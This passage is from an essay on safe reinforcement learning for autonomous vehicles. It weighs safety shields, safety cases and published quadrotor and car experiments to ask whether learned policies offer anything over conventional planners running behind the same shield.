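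The experiments have since become harder. Krasowski's policies drove with a strict proof in recorded German traffic, a demanding test even without pedestrians. Oh and colleagues' robot car received more than 40 sensor values, far too many to calculate the safe set exactly, but it avoided every violation because it could always stop. The rules have also changed, with ISO/PAS 8800 and the UN's reliance on safety cases. Imrie and colleagues cite a complete safety case for a policy on the QCar, a small research vehicle, though the policy's developers applied only part of the method, and did so after building the policy. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) extends such work to vision-language-action models, which combine images, language and driving commands in one network.

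Other recent work resembles what Tambon and colleagues described. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that builds shields automatically, and demonstrates it in small grid worlds where an agent must stay off lava tiles or escape a pursuer. The shielded agents learned quickly, while the unshielded agent in the lava world earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveys a decade of research on robots and vehicles that move among people, and still lists safety verification, the transfer from simulation to reality and uncertain predictions as open problems.

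The 2021 verdict is thus too harsh for today's best experiments. It is still a fair judgment of how far safe reinforcement learning is from a certificate, because even those experiments assumed perfect knowledge of the surroundings or ran entirely in simulation.

### Would any planner do?

The argument so far hardly depends on reinforcement learning. The same proof would hold if a maker put a hand-written planner behind the shield, or a network that imitates human drivers. The UnCoVerCPS car similarly chose among paths that engineers had calculated beforehand. Tambon and colleagues report the claim that only the fault-recovery mechanism needs certifying, and add that it must be easier to certify than the network. A critic can conclude that reinforcement learning contributes nothing to the certificate.

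Oh and colleagues state this objection mathematically. They define a perfect shield as one that passes every action that keeps the car in the largest possible safe set and replaces any other action with one that does. They prove that such a shield completely separates safety from performance. The car stays safe under any learning algorithm, even early in training, and a policy that earns the most reward possible with the shield in place performs as well as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. The policy needs no information about the shield, which acts as part of its environment.

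The theorem confirms that safety comes entirely from the shield. It also supports the first reply to the critic, that a policy trained behind the shield will work with it more smoothly. A policy trained without the shield may keep selecting forbidden actions, which makes the car jerk back and forth at the limit. In *FAITH*, performance fell when the policy was not trained through the shield.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the benefit on their quadrotor, which had to follow a figure of eight that went slightly beyond the permitted area. In simulation, policies trained with the shield and a penalty for its interventions scored up to 214 out of 250, while those trained with neither scored 200. On the real drone the improvement was 20 per cent. But policies trained without the shield and with a simple penalty for breaking the limits scored 210 in simulation and came within 1.5 per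 cent of the shielded ones on the real drone. A conventional planner can also have the shield's condition built in, so that it never proposes a forbidden action. Fewer interventions are therefore a good reason to train a policy with its shield, but they give little reason to prefer a learned policy to a planner.

The second reply is that a reinforcement learning system learns from the consequences of its own actions. Whether the driver behind will make room depends partly on how the merging car moves. Shen and colleagues note that conventional planners rely on hand-tuned costs and simplified models of such interaction, and can freeze in a crowd when every path looks unsafe. They describe one method in which a learned policy sets the robot's share of the effort to avoid a collision, and a conventional algorithm calculates the final speed and direction. A network trained by imitation can learn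 some of how drivers interact from recordings, but it can't try a manoeuvre and see how others respond.

This ability also affects safety, because the premises sometimes fail. If the sensors overstate the gap by 2 metres and the front car brakes hard, a policy that always follows at exactly 22 metres will crash, but one that keeps 30 metres whenever it can will not. Kuutti and colleagues' motorway experiments suggested that reinforcement learning can teach such caution if the reward encourages it. Without the shield, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' policies trained with a moderate penalty for interventions fell from about 214 points to 31. Those trained with a penalty ten times as large stayed at about 211, but even these broke some of the limits. A programmer can also tell a planner to keep 30 metres, so learning has the advantage only where caution is hard to write down, as in a merge.

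The third reply is that a shield lets a car learn on real roads, among real drivers. The drone policies trained with the shield broke their limits in 0.22 per cent of training steps, compared with 82.8 per cent for those trained with neither a shield nor a penalty. The remaining violations occurred because the limits were deliberately softened so that the shield could always find an answer. For a car, this is the least convincing of the replies. A conventional planner doesn't need such training. A policy that is still experimenting will also propose actions close to the limit far more often than a finished one, and a sensor error or an unusually hard-braking driver matters most when the car is near that limit. Waymo avoids exposing the public to this risk by training in simulation and releasing fixed versions.

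The critic is therefore right that the proof would be just as good with another planner. Whether reinforcement learning is worth including depends on how well the car drives within the shield's limits and how much danger it avoids when a premise fails. The second reply gives good reason to expect an advantage in dense, interactive traffic, but the experiments do not yet measure it. Both Oh et al. and Pizarro Bejarano et al. compared learned policies only with other learned policies. A better test would put a learned policy and a good conventional planner behind the same shield and have each merge into the same rush-hour traffic.
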